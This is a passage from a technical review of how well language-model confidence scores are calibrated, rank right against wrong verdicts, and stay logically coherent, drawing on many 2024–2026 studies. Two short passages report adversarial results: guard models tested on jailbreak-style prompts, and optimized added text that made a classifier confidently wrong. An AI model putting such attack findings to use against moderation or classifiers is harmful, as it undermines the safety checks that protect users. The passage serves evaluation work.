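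They also trained a small add-on for several Qwen models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The models whose answer distributions were predicted best were also the best calibrated. This check requires no reference labels, so a developer could use it to look for signs of miscalibration before any cases are labeled.

Classification with a fixed label set is a simpler case of the same theory, because the groups are the labels. But the theory assumes that the test cases resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because people often write the wrong answers. A company's private definition of "high risk" may be another exception, since the training text probably contains no examples of how that company labels its messages. The theory also doesn't cover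 confidence scores that the model writes out.

### What tuning does to calibration

Chatbots receive more training after pretraining, and the kind of training can affect their calibration. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers under the same logarithmic penalty, so the argument for calibration still applies. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones.

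Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right if it answers "high risk" and a 30% chance if it answers "not high risk". If it samples the two labels in those proportions, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always answers "high risk", it is right 70% of the time. Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the model's probability of answering "high risk" towards 100%, even though that answer is right only 70% of the time.

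Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. The base and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization to favor answers that raters prefer, was significantly miscalibrated. Across their experiments, instruction-tuned models were usually overconfident.

A developer can avoid this by choosing a different training objective. Tang and Zheng list two open typed decision models whose objective includes a Brier score, which directly penalizes misplaced confidence.

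Whether tuning improves or worsens calibration also depends on the readout. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) gave models descriptions of people from US Census survey data and asked for the probability of an outcome. When the paper used the probabilities models assigned to multiple-choice answers, base models were underconfident and instruction-tuned models were overconfident. When the models wrote a number instead, the instruction-tuned ones were much better calibrated but lost a little predictive power. These models are old now, but the study is a good reason to check the readout before blaming the model for poor calibration.

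The base models' underconfidence on census questions seems to conflict with their good calibration on trivia. A plausible explanation is that trivia questions and their answers appear all over the web, while a list of one person's survey answers followed by an outcome is much rarer.

### What reasoning does to calibration

Asking a model to reason before answering can also make it poorly calibrated, because it may be unable to predict which answer its reasoning will reach. On mathematics problems, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. Suppose a model reasons through a problem 50 times, reaching the right answer 30 times and different wrong answers the other 20. The most common answer has a confidence of only 0.60, but if most problems follow this pattern, that answer is right nearly every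 time.

Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level problems.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, studied six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They collected 347,496 answers to medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions, along with the models' reasoning. They then trained small separate models to predict whether each answer was right, using the reasoning or the larger model's internal state.

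The best of these predictors had an average ECE of 0.148. Asking the reasoning model to state its own confidence was the worst method, with an ECE of 0.279, and it identified only 14% of the wrong answers. On a set of medical exam questions, nearly every method produced an almost flat reliability curve, so answers with higher scores were barely more likely to be right.

The predictors were trained on ten datasets and tested on six others. A company with a new task would be in a similar position, but predictors trained on its own data might do better. GPT-5 nano graded the open-ended answers, so some of the reference labels are probably wrong. The study left out agreement among samples because generating such long reasoning several times would have taken too much computation.

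### Guard models

A *guard model* labels the prompts that users send to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets, taking confidence from the probabilities of the label tokens. The best average ECE was 0.144 on prompts, from WildGuard, and 0.114 on replies, from MD-Judge. The first version of Meta's Llama Guard averaged 0.285 on prompts and the third version 0.161. On one test set, WildGuard and both of these Llama Guard versions gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 0.90 and were overconfident.

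Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the replies. For the first Llama Guard, ECE ranged from 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 to 0.494 on replies from Solar. A company that switches chatbots should therefore retest its guard model.

Liu and colleagues also tested prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. On these, WildGuard had a high F1, 0.928, but also a high ECE, 0.349. If both figures are right, most of that ECE must come from underconfidence, although the paper's main finding is that guard models are overconfident. An F1 of 0.928 requires an accuracy of at least 86.6%. Since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which is at most 13.4 points. Underconfidence must account for the remaining 21 points or more.

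Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Jev, on similar tasks. On several benchmarks, Jev ranked the cases well but gave bad behavior such low probabilities that a threshold of 0.50 missed much of it.

### Written confidence on ultrasound cases

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean medical society's website. Each model wrote an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The last column of the table shows the Brier score each model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

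| Model | First answer right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.230 | 0.221 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.339 | 0.250 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.459 | 0.246 |

All four models did worse than the constant, although a hospital could set such a constant only after measuring accuracy on its own cases. With 94 cases, the estimates are very uncertain. GPT-5's ECE, for example, could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.28. Han and colleagues also warn that some of the ten bins may hold very few cases.

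The models often stated high confidence in wrong answers. If nearly all of the ECE is overconfidence, each model's average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 0.95 for Gemini, 0.85 for GPT-5, 0.83 for Claude and 0.90 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o would then have been more confident than GPT-5, even though it got far fewer cases right.

Han and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and multiplied the share of runs that chose an answer by the average confidence those runs stated. An answer chosen in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 0.80 scored 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. This lowered ECE for all four models, to 0.098 for GPT-5 and 0.356 for GPT-4o. But multiplying by a number below one lowers confidence, so it would help almost any overconfident model. Han and colleagues also devised and tested the method on the same 94 cases.

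### Rare events in crash reports

In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev 1.13 to find facts in Texas police officers' written accounts of road crashes, such as whether a driver had fallen asleep. They checked its probabilities for 16 yes-or-no questions against 2,416 human judgments of 400 accounts. After they weighted the sample to match the larger set of accounts, the average probability of "yes" was 4.8%, but the true share was 2.7%. A safety office that added up the probabilities to count crashes with these features would overcount them by about 80%.

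Pooled ECE was 0.023, which is almost as large as the base rate of 2.7%, although it would be very good for a common label. Jev's probabilities were still very informative. Their Brier score was 0.0045, much better than the 0.026 from always predicting the base rate.

Rafe and Das also fitted a line between Jev's probabilities and the true rates, after converting both to *log-odds*, where the log-odds of *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)):

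log-odds of the true rate = a + b × log-odds of Jev's probability

Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they aren't extreme enough. Jev's slope was 1.63 and its intercept was −0.82, which implies the following true rates:

| Jev's probability of "yes" | True rate according to the fitted line |
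|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.80 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 98% |

When Jev gives an event a probability of 0.05, its verdict is "no" with a confidence of 0.95. These verdicts are right 99.6% of the time, so Jev is underconfident in its clearest verdicts. It is overconfident when it answers "yes" at a probability of 0.60, because those verdicts are right only about 46% of the time. In both cases, Jev overestimates how common the events are.

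Part of the overstatement comes from rounding. Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers, so the lowest probability it gave was at least 0.01. If only 10 of the inbox company's 10,000 messages were threats, Jev's probabilities would still add up to at least 100.

Whether Jev's probabilities looked too extreme or not extreme enough depended on the reference labels. When Rafe and Das compared Jev with the coded fields on the official crash forms, the slope was below 1 for six of nine questions, which suggests probabilities that are too extreme. When they compared it with people who had read the same accounts, all six slopes they could estimate were above 1. The coded fields often leave out details that the officer wrote in the account, so a correct "yes" from Jev can look like a confident mistake.

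Two frontier models also wrote probabilities for the same accounts. One was well calibrated and the other wasn't, so written confidence is sometimes reliable.

### Whether language models are overconfident

The evidence supports calling language models overconfident for some combinations of model, readout and task, but not for others, though people often describe them as overconfident in general.

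| Models and readout | Task | Direction of the error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, sampled short answers | Trivia and mathematics | Little error | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| Base models, sampled answers after reasoning | Mathematics | Underconfident | Nakkiran and colleagues |
| Base models, token probabilities | Census outcomes | Underconfident | *Evaluating language models as risk scores* |
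| Instruction-tuned models, token probabilities | Census outcomes | Overconfident | *Evaluating language models as risk scores* |
| Guard models, token probabilities | Harmful content | Mostly overconfident | Liu and colleagues |
| Four chat models, written confidence | Ultrasound cases | Overconfident | Han and colleagues |
| Jev | Choosing the better response, alignment set | Overconfident (0.83 confidence, 78% right) | *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* |
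| Jev | Choosing the better response, factual set | Underconfident (0.97 confidence, about 100% right) | *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* |
| Jev | Crash reports | Underconfident on clear verdicts | Rafe and Das |

Overconfidence is most common among tuned models on hard tasks, and underconfidence often appears where nearly all the answers are right. We would expect this if confidence varies less than accuracy. A model that states 85% confidence in every verdict is overconfident by 25 points on a task where it is right 60% of the time, and underconfident by 10 points where it is right 95% of the time. Hard benchmarks will therefore make models look more overconfident than they would be on routine work.

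The readout matters too: in Cook and Song's comparison, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

According to Tang and Zheng's summary, Ibrahim and Zaki's annotation study found that Jev's confidence was better calibrated than the written confidence of most of the language models, but worse than that of the best three. Jev did worst on the empathy task, where it was very confident but its accuracy was close to the base rate.

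High confidence in wrong answers doesn't always mean a model is miscalibrated. Tang and Zheng mention a test in which an agent's wrong choices of software tool had an average confidence of 0.78. A perfectly calibrated model that gave every choice a confidence of 0.78 would be wrong 22% of the time, and its wrong choices would have the same average confidence. To judge the agent's calibration, we also need to know how often its choices at that confidence level were right.

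Someone who wants a wrong verdict can also break a model's calibration. In the study by Xu that Tang and Zheng review, an optimized search found text that could be added to an input without changing the right answer. With this text added, Jev gave a wrong option a probability of at least 0.70 in 45% of the decisions it had originally got right. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary messages may therefore be confidently wrong about a message written to get a wrong verdict.

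## Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

*Discrimination* is how well a classifier's confidence scores rank right verdicts above wrong ones, and it is separate from calibration. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If someone has time to check 200 of every 1,000 verdicts, the scores don't show which to check, and a random 200 will include only about 40 of the 200 mistakes. Suppose another classifier, also right 80% of the time, gives its right verdicts 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.60. It is badly calibrated but has perfect discrimination, so checking the 200 verdicts with the lowest scores will catch every mistake.

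### Two ways to measure separation

Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages with three confidence levels and gets 800 right.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share handled automatically with the threshold here | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 460 | 40 | 50% | 8.0% |
| 0.80 | 240 | 60 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 20.0% |

*AUROC* is the chance that a random right verdict has a higher score than a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. There are 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict here. The right verdict scores higher in 97,600 of them and ties in 42,800, so AUROC is (97,600 + 42,800 / 2) / 160,000, or 0.74. A constant score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

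The AUC figures in earlier sections measure how well a model separates cases that carry a label from cases that don't, not how well its confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If a model is right on 90% of the cases of each of two labels and always states a confidence of 0.90, its AUC is 0.90 for separating the labels but 0.5 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

The last two columns of the table give points on a *risk–coverage curve*. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the software handles automatically, and *selective risk* is the error rate among them. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) summarizes performance at all thresholds with the area under this curve (AURC), where lower is better.

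*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of content moderation, shows how much a useful confidence score can reduce errors. In a random half of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts, 13.6% were wrong, compared with 4.4% in the more confident half. Ranking the cases separately within each benchmark gave nearly the same figure, 4.9%, so the gain didn't come from favoring easy benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate fell by more percentage points, from 46.4% to 33.2%, but was still high in the more confident half.

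### Eleven models and five datasets

Cook and Song compared readouts for classification in November 2026. They tested eleven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. The five datasets covered fact-checking (FEVER, 3 labels), film reviews (SST-5, 5 labels), discussion topics (20 Newsgroups, 20 labels), banking requests (Banking77, 77 labels) and requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150, 151 labels). The averages below leave out the two Llama models.

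| Readout | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 72.4% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 72.2% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Stated phrase from a five-step scale, after the label | 72.3% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Total likelihood of the label's tokens | 72.3% | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Single-letter labels, token probability | 66.7% | 0.76 | 0.26 |

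Most readouts that used token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.77. When the models wrote full labels, sampling and stated confidence had significantly lower AUROCs, ranging from 0.57 to 0.66. Cook and Song think the five-step scale separated right from wrong verdicts less well than percentages did because it has so few steps.

Sampling did badly because the models rarely changed their answer at a temperature of 0.5. Gemma 4 31B gave nearly every verdict a confidence of 1.00, so its sampling score had an ECE of 0.196, close to its error rate of 19.9%.

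Confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones as well with single-letter labels as with full labels, but the letters reduced accuracy, mainly in smaller models. With constrained decoding, using letters lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while accuracy for Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in that family, fell from 63.9% to 54.5%.

Stated phrases had the lowest ECE on average, but not for every model. The best-calibrated combination in the study, with an ECE of 0.053, used token probabilities from Qwen 3.5 9B, length-normalized over only the tokens where labels branch. Normalizing over all the tokens instead raised ECE to 0.328 but left AUROC at 0.79, so a change in the formula can make calibration much worse with little effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

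Jev 1.13 had an accuracy of 78.8%, an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.086 on the same datasets. Qwen 3.5 9B matched its AUROC with an accuracy of 75.0%, and Gemma 4 31B reached an accuracy of 80.2% with an AUROC of 0.78. No open combination beat Jev on both accuracy and AUROC.

Cook and Song used one prompt for each method and dataset, so small gaps between methods might disappear with different wording. They also tested only English text, with one sampling setting and no step-by-step reasoning. The models' training data, including Jev's, may have contained these public datasets.

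### How many thresholds a score offers

Suppose the company in the first table has enough reviewers for 30% of its messages and wants to automate the other 70%. It can't, because with only three confidence levels, it can automate 50% or 80% but nothing in between. *Granularity* is the number of distinct confidence levels at which a threshold can be set. A score can rank verdicts well and still have too few levels to be practical.

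Sun, Sun and Geng measured the granularity of stated confidence for nine models on three yes-or-no datasets: BoolQ (questions about a passage), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). They dropped two of the 27 model-dataset pairs because the models often wrote unreadable JSON. In the other 25, the models used between 1 and 13 confidence levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of cases shared the most common level. GPT-4o mini used only two levels on MNLI.

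Asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the answers with logistic regression raised the median to 228 levels and the maximum to 282, but GPT-5 nano still had only one level.

But ten queries didn't reliably improve the ranking. Sun, Sun and Geng measured this with the area under the precision–recall curve for the positive label. A random ranking would score the base rate, which was 0.62 to 0.66 here. Ten narrow questions beat a single stated score in 4 of 25 combinations, and ten paraphrases did so in 9. The largest gain came from paraphrases, which raised a weak combination, Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, from 0.80 to 0.95.

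Narrow questions lowered the measure in seven of the eight combinations with an accuracy above 90%, while paraphrases never changed it by more than 0.05 in any of the eight. For GPT-4.1 mini on PubMedQA, the measure fell from 0.95 to 0.67 with narrow questions but was 0.96 with paraphrases. The declines among strong models therefore came mostly from the hand-written narrow questions rather than from querying ten times.

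Asking the model for three decimal places worsened the ranking in all six combinations tested. GPT-4o mini's score on PubMedQA fell from 0.94 to 0.58, below that of a random ranking.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same coarseness on tasks with up to ten labels. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review excerpts, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the excerpts. Sending the least confident 23.6% of cases to a person left 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% required sending 39.7%, because no threshold fell between the two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were just as concentrated.

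Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits that the model considered but didn't write. Suppose a model writes "95". For the first digit it gave "9" a probability of 0.7 and "8" 0.3, and for the second it gave "5" 0.8 and "0" 0.2. The new score is the expected value:

10 × (9 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 87 + 4 = 91

This approximates the two digits as independent because an interface normally shows the second digit's probabilities only for the first digit the model actually wrote. It still gave Qwen3-32B at least 630 distinct values on each dataset, and on SST-2 the company could reach 98% accuracy by handing over 28.1% of cases. Averaged over four datasets, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the method mainly adds more thresholds to choose from. It also works only where the provider shows token probabilities.

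### How ties can reverse a comparison

When many verdicts share a score, the way researchers draw the curve between thresholds can decide which method looks best. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy on the cases a model keeps against the share it rejects, and measured the area under that curve. *Linear interpolation* joins the points with straight lines, as if accuracy improved steadily between them. *Stepwise interpolation* keeps accuracy flat until the next real threshold. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B, with each method's rank in brackets:

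| Method | Linear | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated scores | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Sampling falls from first to last because of how the end of the curve is drawn. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the model rejects everything, so a straight line from the last real threshold rises to 1 and adds area that no threshold could achieve. Random scores got 0.65 in this study, roughly the model's accuracy. A constant score would get (0.65 + 1) / 2 = 0.83 with linear interpolation, which is higher than every method in the table. Merdjanovska and colleagues are right to reject linear interpolation for such coarse scores.

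The same problem seems to affect the ranking results of Sun, Sun and Geng. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence hardly varied, and its accuracy matches the share of positive cases, so it apparently gave nearly every case the same label too. Confidence that varies so little should score 0.62 to 0.66 on their measure, but they report 0.812, 0.830 and 0.811, the values that a straight line from 1 down to the base rate would give. Linear interpolation inflates the results for stated confidence, which has few levels, relative to those for ten-query scores, which have many. The effect is small for accurate models, because their curves start near 1 anyway, and it can't explain GPT-4.1 mini's drop to 0.67.

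When many cases have the same confidence score, their order in the file can change the measured accuracy of the cases kept as most confident. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, tested MedGemma, Google's medical model, on images of bowel tissue with nine possible labels. It gave 96% of the images the same confidence. On a subset of 1,800 images, reordering the tied ones moved the average accuracy of the kept cases between 0.328 and 0.386, so Sinhal and colleagues averaged over random orders. That approach suits an organization willing to review a random part of a tied group. A stepwise curve, which adds each tied group all at once, is a better fit for software that treats equal scores alike.

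### Confidence in automated grading

Schools might let a model grade the answers it is sure about and leave the rest to teachers. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, tested this with seven open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model decided whether a student's answer satisfied one item of a marking scheme. The 22,755 responses came from RiceChem (long chemistry answers), SciEntsBank (short science answers) and Beetle (short answers about electrical circuits).

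None of the confidence measures separated right grades from wrong ones well. AUROC averaged between 0.57 and 0.64 for stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, depending on the dataset and the size of the models, and between 0.54 and 0.58 for agreement among five samples. Stated confidence was the best calibrated, with an average expected calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among samples and 0.235 for token probabilities.

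Sampling could hardly have separated right grades from wrong ones any better, because all five samples agreed on 89.5% of cases. Suppose a quarter of the grades are wrong, which is about the average here. Even if every split vote were a mistake, only 42% of the mistakes would score lower than the right grades. The other 58% would tie with them, and AUROC counts each tie as half, so it would be 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71.

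For the four largest models, token probabilities ranked grades better on two of the three datasets. But stated confidence let the models grade more answers automatically at an error rate of 10%:

| Dataset | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token | Automated at 10% error, stated | Automated at 10% error, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.612 | 0.644 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | 0.639 | 0.657 | 31.0% | 19.8% |
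| Beetle | 0.635 | 0.618 | 16.6% | 1.2% |

This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while coverage at a low error rate depends only on the top of it. Suppose 75 of 100 grades are right, and two readouts each have two confidence levels. The first readout puts 60 grades at its higher level, 7 of them wrong. Its AUROC is 0.71, but 11.7% of those 60 grades are wrong, so a school with a 10% error limit can't automate any grading. The second puts only 20 grades at its higher level, 1 of them wrong. Its AUROC is only 0.61, but 5% of those 20 grades are wrong, so the school can automate them. A readout that gives many wrong grades a probability close to 1 will behave like the first.

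Under a 5% limit, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, could grade only 19.5% of SciEntsBank answers, leaving teachers to grade the other four in five. The usual cut-offs would also be misleading, since 86% of the stated and token scores were above 0.80 but only about three-quarters of the grades were right.

### Why the studies disagree

All three studies that tested sampling with one unchanged prompt found that it separated right from wrong verdicts poorly. Results for token probabilities conflict. Cook and Song tested Qwen3-32B and included SST-5, as did Merdjanovska and colleagues. Cook and Song reported an AUROC of 0.77 for the label's total likelihood and 0.70 for a stated percentage, while Merdjanovska and colleagues reported 0.62 for the label's probability and 0.66 for stated confidence.

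The other datasets were different, which may explain part of the gap. The two teams also computed the token score differently. Cook and Song compared the probabilities of all the permitted labels, while Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the label the model wrote. A label with a predictable ending can score highly on that average even when another label was almost as likely. Neither study tested whether this contributes to the gap.

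The prompt used to read token probabilities can also change how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* tested this by placing the same answers after different prompts, using five open models and four sets of questions. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence had 0.702, so which measure did better depended on the prompt. When the models answered with a letter, the prompt mattered much less and never changed which measure did better. The effect is therefore probably weaker in fixed-label classification than in open questions.

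Token probabilities seem to be much less informative about whether a label is right when the model reasons first, perhaps because the reasoning can settle the answer before the model writes the label. When Merdjanovska and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the AUROC of its label probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while the AUROC of its stated confidence stayed at 0.66. The advantage Cook and Song found for token probabilities may therefore not carry over to models that reason first.

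The more favorable results for stated confidence in Sun, Sun and Geng are compatible with the other studies. Their measure tests how well scores separate positive from negative cases, and accurate verdicts produce much of that separation even when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The prompt also affects how informative stated confidence is. MedGemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on the 10,004 images in the main test, and its token probabilities were no more dependable. With the same prompt, Gemma 3, the general model Google built MedGemma from, had an AUROC of 0.70, although it was less accurate (35.5%, against 40.6% for MedGemma). Sinhal and colleagues had chosen that prompt for its macro-F1 and hadn't looked at confidence. With a restructured prompt that used step-by-step rules, MedGemma's stated confidence became informative, with an AUROC of 0.61,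 but its accuracy was lower. A developer who tunes a prompt only for correct labels can make the model's stated confidence uninformative without noticing.

### Matching the readout to the job

| Job | Readout to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Show reviewers the likeliest mistakes first | Token probabilities compared across all the labels | Many providers hide them, and they may fail after reasoning |
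| Read the score as a rough probability, with no labeled cases to correct it | A stated phrase or number | Average gaps of about 15 points are common |
| Automate a precise share of cases | Token probabilities, or stated digits weighted by their probabilities | Both need token access |
| Automate only a small, very reliable share | Whichever readout has the highest coverage at that error rate on the developer's own cases | Needs labeled cases |

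A developer without access to token probabilities can improve on asking the model for a single confidence score. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its two likeliest labels with a confidence for each, and used only the first label and its confidence. This raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.710 and cut ECE from 0.184 to 0.131, but used about a third more tokens. Averaging four stated scores gave an AUROC of 0.705 and many more distinct confidence levels, but used almost four times as many tokens as asking for one score.

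Sampling can also work better when the prompts differ. For MedGemma, agreement among its answers to five versions of the prompt identified reliable verdicts, even though the confidence it stated under the original prompt didn't. Keeping only the cases with the most agreement gave accuracy about 12 points higher than keeping cases at random, averaged over all cut-offs.

P(True) is another option where the provider shows token probabilities, but its benefit varies by task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested it on multiple-choice questions. On a set of science questions, P(True) let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 46.3% of cases at a 10% error rate, compared with 0.9% using the average log probability of the answer's tokens. On questions about common misconceptions, adding up the log probabilities worked better than P(True).

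## Whether answers to related questions fit together

A model's probabilities can be well calibrated and still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a fact-checking site asks a model for the probability that the evidence supports a claim and gets 0.7, then asks for the probability that the evidence does not support it and gets 0.6. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. *Coherence* means that a model's probabilities for logically related questions obey the rules of probability.

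Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns averages over many cases, while coherence concerns each case. Here are invented answers for 1,000 claims, half of them supported:

| Probability of "supported" | Probability of "not supported" | Sum | Claims | Truly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 250 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 250 | 50 |
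| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 250 | 100 |

The answers to each question are perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 500 claims given a 0.7 probability of "supported", 350 are supported. The two probabilities for a claim sum to 1 on average, but they contradict each other on every claim. Conversely, a model that always answers 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent but badly calibrated on these claims.

### A bet that loses either way

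The mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic argument for coherence treats a probability as a fair price. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim is supported and 0.6 that it isn't, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is supported is worth $70, and a ticket that pays $100 if it isn't is worth $60. Someone who trusts both numbers will pay $130 for the pair. Exactly one ticket pays out, so this person loses $30 whether or not the claim is supported. If the probabilities had been 0.4 and 0.3, the same person would sell both tickets for $70, pay out $100, and again lose $30.

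A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities exactly when some probability distribution fits them all.

The same problem can affect software that doesn't place bets. If the site marks a claim "verified" when "supported" scores above 0.5, and "disputed" when "not supported" scores above 0.5, this claim gets both marks. If the developer writes only one of the questions, the mark depends on which one. With scores of 0.4 and 0.3, the software would reject both "supported" and "not supported".

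In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposed using de Finetti's result to test language models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) then measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. The two tickets above have a total stake of $200 and guarantee a profit of $30, so the measure is 0.15. In one real example from the paper, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. Buying a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range guarantees a profit of 0.011.

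### Checks that need no reference labels

These tests use only the model's own answers and the logic that links the questions. Suppose every support ticket belongs to exactly one of three teams, and a model gives these answers about one ticket:

| Check | Rule | Answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Billing" and "not billing" sum to 1 | 0.60 + 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Exclusive labels | "Billing", "technical" and "sales" sum to 1 | 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.19 | 0.14 |
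| Combined labels | "Technical or sales" equals the sum of its parts | 0.44, against 0.35 + 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Question format | The yes-or-no answer for "billing" matches the multiple-choice one | 0.60, against 0.51 | 0.09 |

The logic has to be right. If a ticket can belong to two teams, a sum above 1 is no contradiction.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models often broke such rules in ways that resemble human errors. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, report that GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly but still made some errors with "and" and "or", such as rating two things as more likely to occur together than one of them alone.

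*JevBench* (Feng, 2026) is the broadest test of typed decision models. It applied 50 such rules to 21 openly released models and allowed a gap of up to 0.05. The models did worst on negation. When the second question had a form like "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?", the two probabilities summed to within 0.05 of 1 only 7% of the time on average. Most models passed the tests of whether an answer stayed the same when other questions in the request changed.

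### Ten questions about each of 160 items

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev 1.13 and the open language model Qwen3.8-27B in September 2026. They used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 biomedical research questions. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The research questions have the labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive".

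Each item had ten questions. For each of the three labels, the models had to say whether the label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two labels applied. The tenth was a multiple-choice question with all three labels as options. The questions gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

Li and colleagues obtained Qwen's probabilities both from the first token of its answer and from numbers it wrote in JSON. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning.

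| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Judged by its first-token probabilities, Qwen often rejected both a label and its negation. For the label meaning that the second sentence follows from the first, the label averaged 0.11 and its negation only 0.42, although the two should sum to 1. Qwen's stated probabilities tended to err in the other direction, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities are obtained. The stated probabilities broke the rule less often than Jev's, but by more when they did. About 70% of them were exactly 0.95 or 0.05, so a pair of these sums to 1 when the two values differ and misses by 0.9 when they are the same.

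Jev's answers vary slightly between runs, so even a coherent system with the same noise would deviate slightly from 1. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and estimated that this noise alone would cause a deviation of 0.013. Jev's actual deviation is about five times as large.

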